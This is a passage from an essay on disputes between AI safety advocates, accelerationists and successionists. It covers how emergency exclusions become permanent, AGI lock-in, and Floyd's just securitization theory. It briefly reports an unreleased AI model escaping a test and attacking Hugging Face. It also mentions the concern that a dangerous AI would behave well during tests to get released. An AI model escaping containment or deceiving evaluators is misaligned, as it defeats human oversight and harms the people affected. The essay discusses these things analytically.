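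| | What is in danger | What threatens it | What the speaker wants | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Everyone alive | Superhuman AI that nobody can control | A worldwide halt, enforced by airstrikes if necessary | Policymakers and the public |
| Andreessen | Growth, and the lives technology could save | Regulation and the ideas behind it | Free markets and faster development | Engineers, founders and investors |
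| Beff | The growth of intelligence and civilisation | Central control | Freedom to experiment, and intelligence that isn't biological | Online followers who work in technology |
| Thiel | Freedom and scientific progress | A world state that promises safety | No specific programme | Invited or paying listeners, then religious conservatives |
| Sutton | Cooperation without a central authority | Control based on fear | Acceptance of succession, voluntary where possible | Researchers |
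| Faggella | The growth of intelligence beyond humanity | AI that remains a tool for ever, or an unworthy successor | Agreement on what would make a successor worthy | Leaders in AI and policy |

### Predictions about deaths and complaints about values

These texts contain two kinds of accusation. The first is that the other side's actions will kill people. "Superhuman AI will kill everyone" and "delaying AI will cost lives" are predictions whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's values. The second is that the other side's values are intolerable. For instance, a commenter in the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls Beff's version of the philosophy "completely anti-human", and Andreessen describes his opponents' ideas as part of a campaign "against life".

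Whether people see an action or a set of values as the threat affects what they can reasonably demand. We can forbid a deadly action and leave alone anyone who obeys, but if the values themselves are the threat, their holders remain a threat even when they obey every law. Treating values as the threat requires something like the argument Carlsmith examined, that a future under anyone else's values would be nearly worthless.

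Critics have said that Beff doesn't care whether the AIs that replace us are conscious. The essay *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls this charge false. Beff tells readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence because he expects conscious systems to outcompete it. So he does value consciousness, and his critics disagree with his prediction. That prediction seems shaky, since nobody knows whether consciousness helps a system compete, but critics can dispute it without treating him as an enemy of all conscious beings.

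Musk combined the two accusations in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. He warned that "extinctionists", environmentalists who would like humanity to die out, might program AI to share their goal. Almost everyone finds the goal repellent, but it is dangerous only if its supporters gain control of a very capable AI and want to impose it by force. Musk's warning is therefore a reason to be careful about who controls such systems, but not much of a reason to impose other restrictions on a few extinctionists who have decided not to have children.

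### How alike the accusations are

Extinction is a factual prediction, not an insult, so safety advocates often object when commentators describe the two sides as mirror images. But accelerationists also make a factual prediction when they say that delay kills. One commenter on Yudkowsky's article wrote that a thirty-year ban would be "mass manslaughter, maybe mass murder" to someone who cares mostly about people now alive and thinks only AI can cure ageing, and put the deaths from ageing during such a ban at between 1.9 and 3.8 billion.

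A rough calculation, which comes from neither side, shows that they would have to disagree about how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction and how many deaths AI would prevent. At current rates, about 1.9 billion people will die of all causes in the next thirty years, so the commenter's lower figure is already generous. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths, a thirty-year pause would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 24 percentage points (1.9 billion divided by the roughly 8 billion people alive). If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, the threshold would be 2.4 percentage points.

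Another commenter put the risk at about 1 percent and called Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged" at that level, but said that everyone would join him if the risk were above 50 percent. Somebody replied that 1 percent of 8 billion is still 80 million people. On the figures above, that would justify a lot of safety research, but not a thirty-year pause that led to 190 million deaths. The case for a pause would be much stronger if the calculation included the future generations who would never live if humanity went extinct, and weaker if it included the wars that enforcing a pause might cause.

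This part of the dispute looks open to bargaining. The commenter who estimated the risk at 1 percent offered to support restrictions in return for far more spending on life extension and on raising human intelligence by other means. Someone replied that practically everyone working on AI alignment would happily fund the life-extension research. Both want people not to die, so new evidence about the risks could in principle lead them to agree.

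The accusations differ more in how bad and how permanent the harm would be. Deaths during a delay would be terrible, but the survivors could reverse the policy, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. The world state Thiel fears comes closer to Yudkowsky's scenario, because a totalitarian government with no rivals might last a very long time, but it would take more steps to reach. International inspections of nuclear facilities, which began in the 1950s, have not led to a world government. Inspectors of computer chips might gain more power than nuclear inspectors, since computers are used for almost everything, and a sensible treaty would have to limit what they could look at.

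The successionists' reply, that attachment to the human species is a prejudice, differs in kind because it involves no prediction. It has some force, since if an AI could suffer and love, it would be hard to explain why its suffering should count for nothing just because it ran on silicon. But someone can accept this and still object to being replaced, just as a tenant can object to being evicted without thinking the next tenant is inferior. The charge of speciesism is therefore a response to people who deny that AIs could ever matter, but it does little to answer those who ask who gave anyone the right to decide that humans should be replaced.

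### How each precaution becomes evidence

In what international relations scholars call a "security dilemma", one state arms to defend itself, its neighbour sees this as aggression and arms too, and both end up less safe. The dispute over AI follows a similar pattern. Safety advocates who fear a catastrophe ask for chip tracking and international inspections, but Thiel regards such institutions as parts of a future tyranny. Investors who dislike regulation then pay for campaigns against it, and safety advocates conclude that companies will never restrain themselves, so stronger rules are needed.

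Musk's falling-out with Page may be an early case. Musk has said that he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because Page, whose company then led the field, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT, and Google hurried to catch up. Founding OpenAI as a precaution thus helped start a race among several developers, though other companies would probably have built similar systems before long.

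In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people inside and outside the industry took this as proof that developers needed to slow down. In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Wakefield (2026) accepts that AI poses some real risks but sees this reaction as panic. She compares it to alarm about climate change, which in her view also let experts claim authority by announcing a catastrophe and offering to hold it back. She writes that if a surveillance state arrives, "it may well come in the name of safety".

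Some governments have used fear in that way, so her suspicion is reasonable. But the breach did happen, and she offers no way to tell a justified alarm from an unjustified one. She also ends with an alarm of her own, saying that the "ultimate apocalypse that threatens America" is the loss of the frontier, by which she means the freedom to experiment at the edge of what is possible.

An escalation of this kind can slow down if each side can reassure the other, but Thiel's theory makes reassurance very hard. He told his audience that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". A safety advocate can therefore fit the pattern either by describing a danger or by promising that the treaty will be harmless. Lichtenberg concludes that if regulators are the Antichrist's legionnaires, nobody can discuss any regulation of AI in good faith.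 Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* likewise summarises Thiel's view as being that whoever slows things down "is preparing the ground for the Antichrist".

Some safety arguments have a related weakness. If a dangerous AI would behave well during tests in order to get released, good test results can't fully reassure anyone. But researchers can investigate this danger in ways they can't investigate a prophecy, by examining a model's internal workings or setting up situations in which it could gain by cheating.

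Both sides also dismiss the other's beliefs as financially motivated. Lichtenberg notes how closely Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his companies, and Sutton says that those who spread fear of AI profit from it. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim carefully, but the person making the claim can still be right. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Thiel's old friend Joe Lonsdale instead cites Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump as a reason to hear him out, though success with such bets seems weak evidence that he is right about the Antichrist.

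### Money, laws and violence

Despite the talk of murder and the Antichrist, most of what followed in 2025 and 2026 was ordinary politics. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who want strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favor such laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026.

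Lawmakers have given neither camp everything it wanted, and US policy remains far from both a worldwide halt and a complete absence of rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September California required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

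There have also been threats and some violence. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat it linked to a former associate of the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI.

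Yudkowsky has said that he wants governments to enforce a treaty, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and would also be useless because it couldn't stop AI development worldwide. But people who believe that everyone is about to die may turn to violence rather than wait for a treaty. This risk gives safety advocates a strong reason to condemn such attacks clearly, and it gives their opponents new evidence that the warnings are dangerous. It doesn't make the warnings false or mean that people who believe them should keep quiet.

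Some statements have crossed political lines. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. All of them favoured restraint, so the statement united left and right more than it united safety advocates with accelerationists. The employees' letter of July 2026 came somewhat closer to uniting those two camps, since people building the most capable models signed it.

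### How common these views are

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. About 38 percent said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about AI's effects, about 35 percent chose slower progress, and the rest chose the current speed. Most of those who chose faster progress are probably not strict accelerationists, because about 70 percent of all the researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, which is far below Yudkowsky's estimate but still significant.

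The American public seems much more cautious. When the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults in 2025, only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation, while 64 percent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for restraint, so its choice of questions may have pushed answers towards caution, but the gap is large.

The public has only partly accepted Yudkowsky's claim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested different messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk motivated them least, across every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. In the researchers' wider work in five countries, about 60 percent of people said they worried about losing control of AI, and only 31 percent were confident that it would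 benefit humanity, but respondents ranked it well below problems such as war and unemployment. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise people behind AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to make the existential message look weak. In the Copenhagen School's terms, safety advocates have made a securitizing move, but much of the audience only half believes it and few people act on it.

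None of these surveys asked whether AI should replace humanity, so the evidence on successionism is mostly anecdotal. When Carson said at a later Worthy Successor symposium in New York that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella joked that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

### Who would get nothing

None of the texts described here demands that people with opposing values lose their property, their votes or their share of the post-AI future. Andreessen invites his opponents to change their minds. Thiel sounds closer to making such a demand when he calls some of his opponents the Antichrist's legionnaires.

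Yudkowsky's ban would still burden some people much more than others. Someone who wanted a quiet life on Earth could have it without superintelligence, while Beff would lose what he cares about most. The ban doesn't mention any value system, and Beff would keep his money and his freedom to argue. But if the ban became permanent, he could never have the future he wants.

Faggella's definition of a worthy successor comes closest to excluding people, because an intelligence that decides the future path of life in humanity's place leaves every human group, including successionists, without a say. It might treat humans generously, and Faggella would presumably call it unworthy if it didn't, but people who had lost control couldn't make it do so. The definition also leaves unclear who "you" refers to. If a few developers would gladly hand over the future and several billion other people would not,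 the developers' preference would hardly settle whether to do it.

Sutton is the most explicit about other people's claims on the future. He told Patel it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one person wants, because others want different things and the result is conflict. He would rather people looked after their own lives and families, and he thinks any change should be voluntary. This is close to an argument for sharing the future, but it is hard to reconcile with his prediction that the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power, whether or not everyone else agrees. Sutton doesn't explain what people who declined to take part would be left with.

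## How a temporary exclusion becomes permanent

If AI controllers excluded a value system, they would probably call the measure temporary. Governments have usually said the same about emergency powers, and many of those powers ended. Others have outlasted the events that prompted them by decades, and advanced AI could make such cases much more common.

### Emergencies that outlast their occasion

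In November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency and froze Iranian government property. The hostages came home in January 1981. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that presidents have renewed the emergency ever since, most recently in November 2025. A separate Iran emergency dates from 1995, and the White House still called the threat "unusual and extraordinary" when it renewed that emergency in March 2026. The 1995 emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, which suggests that the yearly review isn't very thorough.

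Most American emergencies end, though. Presidents declared 33 between November 1979 and 14 September 2001, by a count of the Brennan Center's list. Of these, 23 have ended, nine are still in force, and one was apparently neither renewed nor terminated. A few of the 23 were merged into other emergencies, as when a 1990 emergency over chemical and biological weapons was replaced in 1994 by a broader one that is still in force.

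Many of the emergencies that ended concerned a particular government. The one over Nicaragua ended in 1990 after the Sandinistas lost an election, and the one over Panama ended that year after American troops removed Manuel Noriega. A 1986 law had listed what South Africa's government must do, including releasing Nelson Mandela, and President George H. W. Bush lifted that emergency in 1991 when he judged that the government had complied. The emergencies over terrorism, drug trafficking and weapons proliferation continue, and no government can surrender on behalf of any of these. A value system has no government either, so if controllers excluded successionists until they stopped being dangerous, nobody would have the authority to announce that they had stopped.

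The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force follows the same pattern. Congress passed it three days after the September 11 attacks, with one dissenting vote. It allows the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who harboured them, and it has no end date. Later administrations applied it to "associated forces", including the Islamic State group, which took that name long after 2001. In December 2025, 22 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell, Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war with Iraq but left the 2001 authorisation in place.

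Comparative research finds a similar mixture. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024) examined how fast countries regained their earlier institutions and civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, while others took a long time or may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more extra power during an emergency. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, which the two wrote with Mahdi Khesali, classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful. This category includes emergencies that run past the constitution's time limit, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Introduction* (2024) to their book. Political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. One likely reason is that a government can keep claiming that plotters remain more easily than it can deny that a flood has receded.

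Emergencies can also change the system that is supposed to end them. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of this may be because the same crises cause both the emergencies and the erosion. But in Turkey, as Lührmann and Rooney recount, the emergency declared after the failed coup of 2016 was meant to last three months. It lasted two years and ended only after President Erdoğan's re-election. By then he had also changed the constitution to give the presidency more power.

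### Why temporary measures stay

Emergency measures create jobs, budgets and expertise, and the people who gain these are also the ones asked whether the danger has passed. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) describes invitation-only working groups in which intelligence services share details of cyber threats with selected industries. It argues that these groups help maintain a permanent cyber emergency, which businesses can cite to justify investment or staff surveillance. The paper adds that governments could exaggerate or even fabricate threats, but this is a claim about incentives, not evidence that they did.

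The people a measure harms may also lose the means to oppose it. The International Law Association reports that after the 2016 coup attempt, the Turkish authorities closed more than 2,000 associations, trade unions, schools and other bodies and confiscated their assets. Those bodies might otherwise have paid for lawyers and campaigns.

Repeal is risky for politicians. If a minister ends a measure and an attack follows, her opponents will blame her. She may risk less by keeping a measure that was never needed, because the people it hurts may be few and unpopular, and they can't show what would have happened without it.

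Quiet years then seem to prove that the measure works, as when China points to the absence of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2017. Such evidence is weak because exclusion removes most of the information that could clear the group. Suppose, as an invented example, that we think a group is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A dangerous group would cause a serious incident in one year out of five if left free, but in only one year out of a hundred if excluded. A harmless group never would. Ten quiet years of freedom should lower our estimate that the group is dangerous from 50 percent to about 10 percent, while ten quiet years of exclusion should lower it only to 47 percent.

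Some exceptional measures formally end but continue in another form. France ended its state of emergency two years after the 2015 Paris attacks, but first moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Britain stopped detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial in 2005, after its highest court ruled against the practice, and replaced detention with "control orders" that could also apply to citizens. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, credit the economist Robert Higgs with a detailed study of this "ratchet" effect in the United States, where government power grew in each crisis and then only partly receded. Amnesty International's *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur* summarises a finding that governments' promises to use intrusive security technology only in exceptional cases "rarely hold". The finding probably overstates how often such promises fail, because investigators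 of abuse tend to see the worst cases.

Time limits help less than one might expect. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, finds that renewal has become routine in France and Israel, and concludes that the hard part is designing a credible way to force an emergency to end. The United States tried to do this in the 1970s. A Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Little, writing for History.com, links the inquiry to revelations such as Watergate and the bombing of Cambodia, which had made Congress suspicious of presidents. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four emergencies and introduced the yearly renewals that presidents now issue routinely.

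### Exclusions that ended

Elections, parliaments and courts have sometimes forced an end to emergency rule. During India's emergency of 1975–77, Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to limit judicial review of emergencies. She then called an election, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* notes that the amendment was later reversed. In South Korea in December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences to reach the chamber and voted down martial law within hours.

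England's exclusion of Catholics from Parliament is a closer parallel, because it targeted people for their beliefs. The original fear had some basis, since the Pope had declared Elizabeth I deposed in 1570 and a few Catholics had plotted to kill her. But Parliament passed the law barring Catholics from both houses in 1678, during a panic over a plot that the clergyman Titus Oates had invented. A court convicted Oates of perjury seven years later, but the ban lasted until 1829.

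The exclusion of Catholics from Parliament ended largely because some Catholics still had political power. Irish Catholics had regained the vote in 1793, and in 1828 they elected Daniel O'Connell, who couldn't take his seat because he was Catholic. The Duke of Wellington's government gave way because it feared a rebellion in Ireland. The Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, had no such power. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209, and by 1350 none were left in Europe.

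### What AGI could change

Rulers who want to keep an exclusion in place have always been limited by their own deaths, by successors with different ideas, and by their need for other people's help. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence could remove all three limits. It claims that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. It doesn't claim that anyone will build them or that doing so would be good.

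They argue that people forget or reinterpret what an institution's founders wanted, but that an institution can preserve digital information by keeping copies in several places, comparing them regularly and repairing any that have changed. Besides a written text, it could store an entire AI that understands the founders' goals. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares consulting such an AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

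The institution also has to enforce its goals. Its founders could build every military and police AI to obey the constitution and watch for attempts to build disloyal systems. They could periodically reload the original AI to check that later versions had not drifted.

Finally, for the exclusion to become permanent, no outsider can be strong enough to intervene. This would be the case if one country, company or coalition dominated the world. MacAskill adds that rival powers could reach a similar result through a treaty that AIs enforced on both sides.

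MacAskill also describes ways an exclusion could last without much enforcement. If the people in control lived indefinitely, they would never hand over power to successors with fresh views. People who could choose the preferences of the AIs and children they created might design later generations to approve of the exclusion. Under social pressure, people might even alter their own minds to feel an unshakeable abhorrence of views their community condemned.

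The division of space could by itself make an early exclusion permanent. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever received them first could keep them indefinitely. Supporters of a value system that was excluded only during the allocation might later regain all their rights but have no star systems left to claim.

He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because rulers who could change a policy but never will matter as much as rulers who can't. He isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future could be by about a third.

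### Doubts about very long lock-in

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he says this is one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He also mentions a critique on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Conflict among the controllers is one reason to doubt that the exclusion would become permanent. A dozen controllers might agree to exclude successionists and then quarrel over everything else, and one faction might seek the excluded group's support. AI enforcement would prevent this only if the controllers first agreed on what to enforce and trusted the systems enforcing it.

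They might also write the rules badly. A ban on successionists owning star systems would have to cover people who had merged with AIs and copies of people who had changed their minds, and whoever wrote it would probably not foresee most such cases. But the resulting mistakes could widen the exclusion as easily as end it, and the institution would preserve them along with everything else.

Competition seems the strongest objection to the idea that an exclusion could become permanent. A rival state could take in the excluded people, or outgrow an institution that spent its resources on enforcing old rules. Competition would not help if one power already dominated the world, or if defence were much easier than attack, and nobody knows whether defence will be easier. These objections make a lock-in of millions of years quite uncertain, but they give much less reason to expect an exclusion to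 end within a century.

### How much the chance of repeal matters

This illustrative calculation doesn't come from any of the writers above. If an exclusion has the same chance r of repeal each year, the probability that it is still in force after t years is (1 − r)^t. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having been repealed, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − r) years.

| Chance of repeal each year | Half-life | In force after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
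|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth lower each year | None | 72% | 60% | 60% |

Suppose controllers wrongly judge successionism to be dangerous and exclude its supporters. If the exclusion has a 5 percent chance of being repealed each year, most successionists would probably live to see the mistake corrected. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the exclusion would probably last longer than the time between Titus Oates's England and today. The difference might be hard to notice in the first few years, because in both cases repeal is unlikely in any given year.

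The last row corresponds to what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and so on. The exclusion begins with the same 5 percent chance of repeal as in the first row, but the controllers become slightly harder to overrule each year, so there is a 60 percent chance that the exclusion never ends.

Even in the first row, if controllers allocated the stars just ten years after the exclusion began, there would be a 60 percent chance that successionists were still excluded then.

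### How a safety rule can carry a creed

People who write an exclusion rule have to describe the referent object, the thing they want to protect, and they tend to describe it in terms of their own values. Departures from those values can then look like damage to the object.

A classical utilitarian who controlled the most capable AI might write a rule against giving resources to anyone who would "permanently and drastically reduce the welfare the future could contain". This sounds like ordinary protection against catastrophe, but it would also apply to a group that wanted a galaxy in order to leave it wild. A wild galaxy contains almost no welfare compared with one full of happy minds, so the group would count as a threat even though it had attacked nobody. A negative utilitarian might write a rule against "creating avoidable suffering", which could exclude the classical utilitarian, since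 a huge population created to be happy would probably include some unhappy minds. Each would see their own rule as neutral, partly because it would never exclude them.

Rules vary in how much they reflect a particular creed. China's test for harm to the "national image" reflects one heavily, whereas German courts in party-ban cases defend principles that most parties can share. A rule against taking other people's resources by force would probably reflect a creed even less, but whoever wrote it would still have to decide who owns which resources.

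People have often softened such rules by interpreting them differently than their writers intended. An AI built to enforce exactly what the writers meant would prevent this. MacAskill warns that the world might commit only to some minimal moral norms and find that they lead to a much wider lock-in.

### The danger of excluding too late

Tolerating an aggressive value system could be irreversible too, because its holders, if they took control, could use the same AI enforcement against everyone else. MacAskill acknowledges that declining to lock in one's values can seem "morally reckless", since a fascist regime might later take over. He also points out that a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy. Since anyone can make this argument, it isn't enough to decide whom to exclude.

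Its force depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. If attack is easy, even a small share might let an aggressive group seize the rest, which would raise the probability of seizure in the earlier calculation of how much others would lose by giving a rival a share. If defence is easy, the group could not conquer its neighbours, but they could not stop it from creating minds to torture. A group that wanted to do that would therefore be dangerous in either case, unlike one that only wanted a wild galaxy.

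Controllers who were unsure could withhold a group's share without giving it to anyone else, then hand it over if they later found they had been wrong. If they had already divided it among themselves, they would have to take it back from people able to defend it.

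## When an existential-threat claim is justified, and how it can be withdrawn

Controllers who held a group's share in reserve would eventually have to decide whether the group was dangerous enough to lose it. The Copenhagen School offers no test for this, because it studies how people make and accept claims about threats, whether or not the claims are right. Rita Floyd tries to supply one in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She borrows from just war theory, which addresses when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight, because war and securitization both involve measures that most people would normally find unacceptable.

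### Floyd's conditions

In *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium with four critics, Floyd restated her "just securitization theory". Under this theory, an actor may securitize an issue only if five conditions hold. The last column applies them to excluding a value system, a case Floyd doesn't discuss.

| Condition | What Floyd requires | What AI controllers would have to show |
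|---|---|---|
| Just reason | An objective threat that is likely enough to destroy something or its essential character | The group would probably do such harm, however people feel about its values |
| Just referent | The thing in danger meets basic human needs and respects those of outsiders | They are protecting people, or an order that treats people decently, and not just their own rule |
| Right intention | The actor sincerely wants to protect what it says it is protecting | They aren't after the group's share |
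| Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only the protection counts as a good | The added safety outweighs what the excluded people lose, without counting the extra galaxies everyone else gains |
| Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful options | Exclusion would work better than a smaller share, inspections or doing nothing |

The first condition alone would allow many existential-threat claims. Almost any rival could change a society's "essential character", so someone who accepted the argument Carlsmith examined could call every other value system a threat. The second condition rules out many of these claims. Floyd counts autonomy as a basic human need and concludes that only democratic states deserve this kind of defence. A coalition of companies trying to preserve its own control over AI would probably fail her test, but it could pass if it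 were protecting people from torture, because human beings qualify for defence in their own right.

Three further conditions govern how the actor behaves. Its measures must address only the threat, do as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. The actor has a duty to stop securitizing once the threat has gone, or immediately if the securitization was unjust from the start. Floyd's criteria are deliberately demanding, and she accepts that perhaps no real securitization has ever met them all.

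### From permission to duty

Meeting these conditions makes securitization permissible, but not obligatory. Floyd argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her later book *The Duty to Secure*, that the duty usually arises only after somebody has tried the less harmful options at least once without success. Before then, the case for securitization rests on a forecast, which Floyd thinks isn't strong enough to override the moral value of letting people choose how to respond. Trying other options can also make securitization unnecessary. A government might think securitization the best response to ten threats but have the resources for only five, and then find that milder measures had partly dealt with some of them. But a state under missile attack, for example, doesn't have to try diplomacy before shooting the missiles down.

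Some philosophers would object that we ought to choose securitization if it is the best option. Helen Frowe argues that a bystander must usually divert a runaway trolley if doing so means it kills one person instead of five. Floyd replies that the bystander has no third option, so diverting the trolley is already a last resort. This reply handles the trolley example but answers the broader objection less well, because a controller's freedom to choose seems a weak reason for letting strangers die. Floyd's point about evidence is more convincing, because trying a milder measure can show that a forecast was wrong.

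Lock-in makes this harder, because a trial is useful only if people can recover from its failure. Controllers could test inspections on a group that held one star system, but they could not safely test giving a possible aggressor a third of the galaxy. They might therefore claim that their situation was like the missile attack. They would have a better case if they had already run small trials while mistakes were still reversible.

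### Who decides that a threat is real

In a student thesis, Nathalie Rataj objects that Floyd's theory depends on identifying real threats, even though other people's capabilities and intentions are highly uncertain. Floyd answers that we should judge by the available evidence, as we do in self-defence. That is reasonable, but honest people can still interpret the same evidence differently, and AI controllers might hold most of the evidence.

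Wæver is sceptical of general principles for deciding what to securitize. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) explains that he regards each political situation as unique and thinks people have to take responsibility for a choice that no objective fact about the threat can settle. This view may accurately describe how such decisions feel, but it gives an excluded group little to appeal to. Under Floyd's theory, the group's members could at least say which condition the controllers had failed to meet.

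Floyd doesn't require an audience's consent. She also doesn't require the actor to have legitimate authority, because she wants the theory to cover groups other than states. She expects her conditions on the referent object and on intention to exclude actors who mainly serve themselves. The missing safeguards would matter for AI controllers, because they would be judging their own intentions and perhaps nobody else could overrule them. A version of the theory for their case should probably add an independent judge and a right of reply, both of which German law gives a political party facing a ban.

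The criminologist Ian Loader, one of the critics in the symposium by Floyd and colleagues, doubts that people in an emergency would use the theory. He thinks they may deny that they are securitizing anything and will say there is no time for ethics. Floyd answers that in 2020 the British government had two weeks between first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and imposing a legal lockdown. She also hopes her conditions could become as familiar as those of just war theory, which governments feel obliged to address when they fight.

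Her comparison also supports the worry that a list of conditions can be used to construct pretexts. She notes that George W. Bush's administration linked its policy of pre-emptive defence in Iraq to the UN Charter. An AI controller could likewise claim, in a polished document, to have met every condition, and a capable AI would make such a document very easy to produce. Floyd concedes that governments abuse the rules of war, but thinks the rules still help critics to hold them to account. This seems right as long as the critics have some power. Some conditions would also be harder to fake than others. If outsiders took part in inspections, for example, a claim that the inspections failed would be much easier to check than a claim of good intentions.

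### A group that wants outsiders to suffer

Suppose a coalition of companies and governments controls the most capable AI and is about to divide up the resources of space. It wants to give nothing to a group whose members believe that the suffering of outsiders is good in itself. The table applies Floyd's conditions to this invented case, but the judgements in it are not her own.

| Facts | How the conditions apply | Measure they support |
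|---|---|---|
| Belief without means: the members praise cruelty but have no way to inflict it on a large scale | Serious harm is not yet likely | Monitoring for attempts to acquire the means, with no loss of ordinary rights |
| Means without intent: they could create digital minds and torment them, but treat cruelty as a subject for stories and rituals | The possible harm is enormous but seems unlikely | A capped share, with the inspections that anyone else with such means would face |
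| Means and intent, and inspections work | The threat is real, but a less harmful measure can stop it | A capped share that includes no machines able to run minds |
| Means and intent, and nothing milder works | All five conditions can hold, if the coalition doesn't profit | Exclusion from all resources that the group would control itself, with regular reviews |

A group that holds threatening beliefs but lacks the means to act on them is harder to judge here than in a party ban. Unlike a court asking whether a party could achieve its aims, the coalition would itself be supplying the means, because a galaxy full of computers could run a vast number of tormented minds. It should therefore consider what the members could do with their share as well as what they can do now. It could give them land, long lives and comfortable homes without giving them computers that nobody inspects.

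Limiting what the group can do with its share would help more than making the share smaller. In the earlier model of a rival's share, suppose each unit of resources does nine times as much harm in the group's hands as it would do good in ours (k = 9). If the group receives 1 percent of all resources and takes no more, the value of the future falls from 1 to 0.90. If inspections prevent the cruelty and the group's other projects are merely worthless to us, the value is 0.99. These averages also don't show what happens to the victims. One percent of the reachable universe could contain far more suffering than human history has, and the minds suffering it would have a complaint however well everyone else lived.

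Floyd's theory values everything other than human beings only for its contribution to human needs. Taken literally, it would not permit anyone to securitize a plan to torture digital minds if no human was at risk. If such minds could suffer, the theory should cover them too.

Evidence of intent would have to come mainly from what members did. Building machines for the purpose, or repeatedly hiding computers from inspectors, would be much stronger evidence than owning a cruel book.

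Even full exclusion should leave an excluded group's members with food, medical care, a home and a way to challenge the decision. Their children, and anyone who left the group, should be able to receive a share of the withheld resources. If the coalition divided those resources among its own members, nobody could tell whether it had acted from fear or greed.

### Trade, and payment for not doing harm

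Most value systems are very different from this one, and moral trade may remove much of the reason for excluding them. For example, someone who cares most about farm animals might give money to the poor if a friend who cares most about poverty stops eating meat. *Moral Trade* (2015), by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses such exchanges and explains that they are difficult because each person has to trust the other to keep the bargain and to be honest about what she would have done without it.

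William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider trade on a much larger scale in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will come to agree on the right values, but think the future could still go very well if people who care about what is right have enough power to trade with those who want other things. For instance, successionists might promise never to displace humans who want to stay in charge of their own lives, in return for distant star systems where AIs could develop freely.

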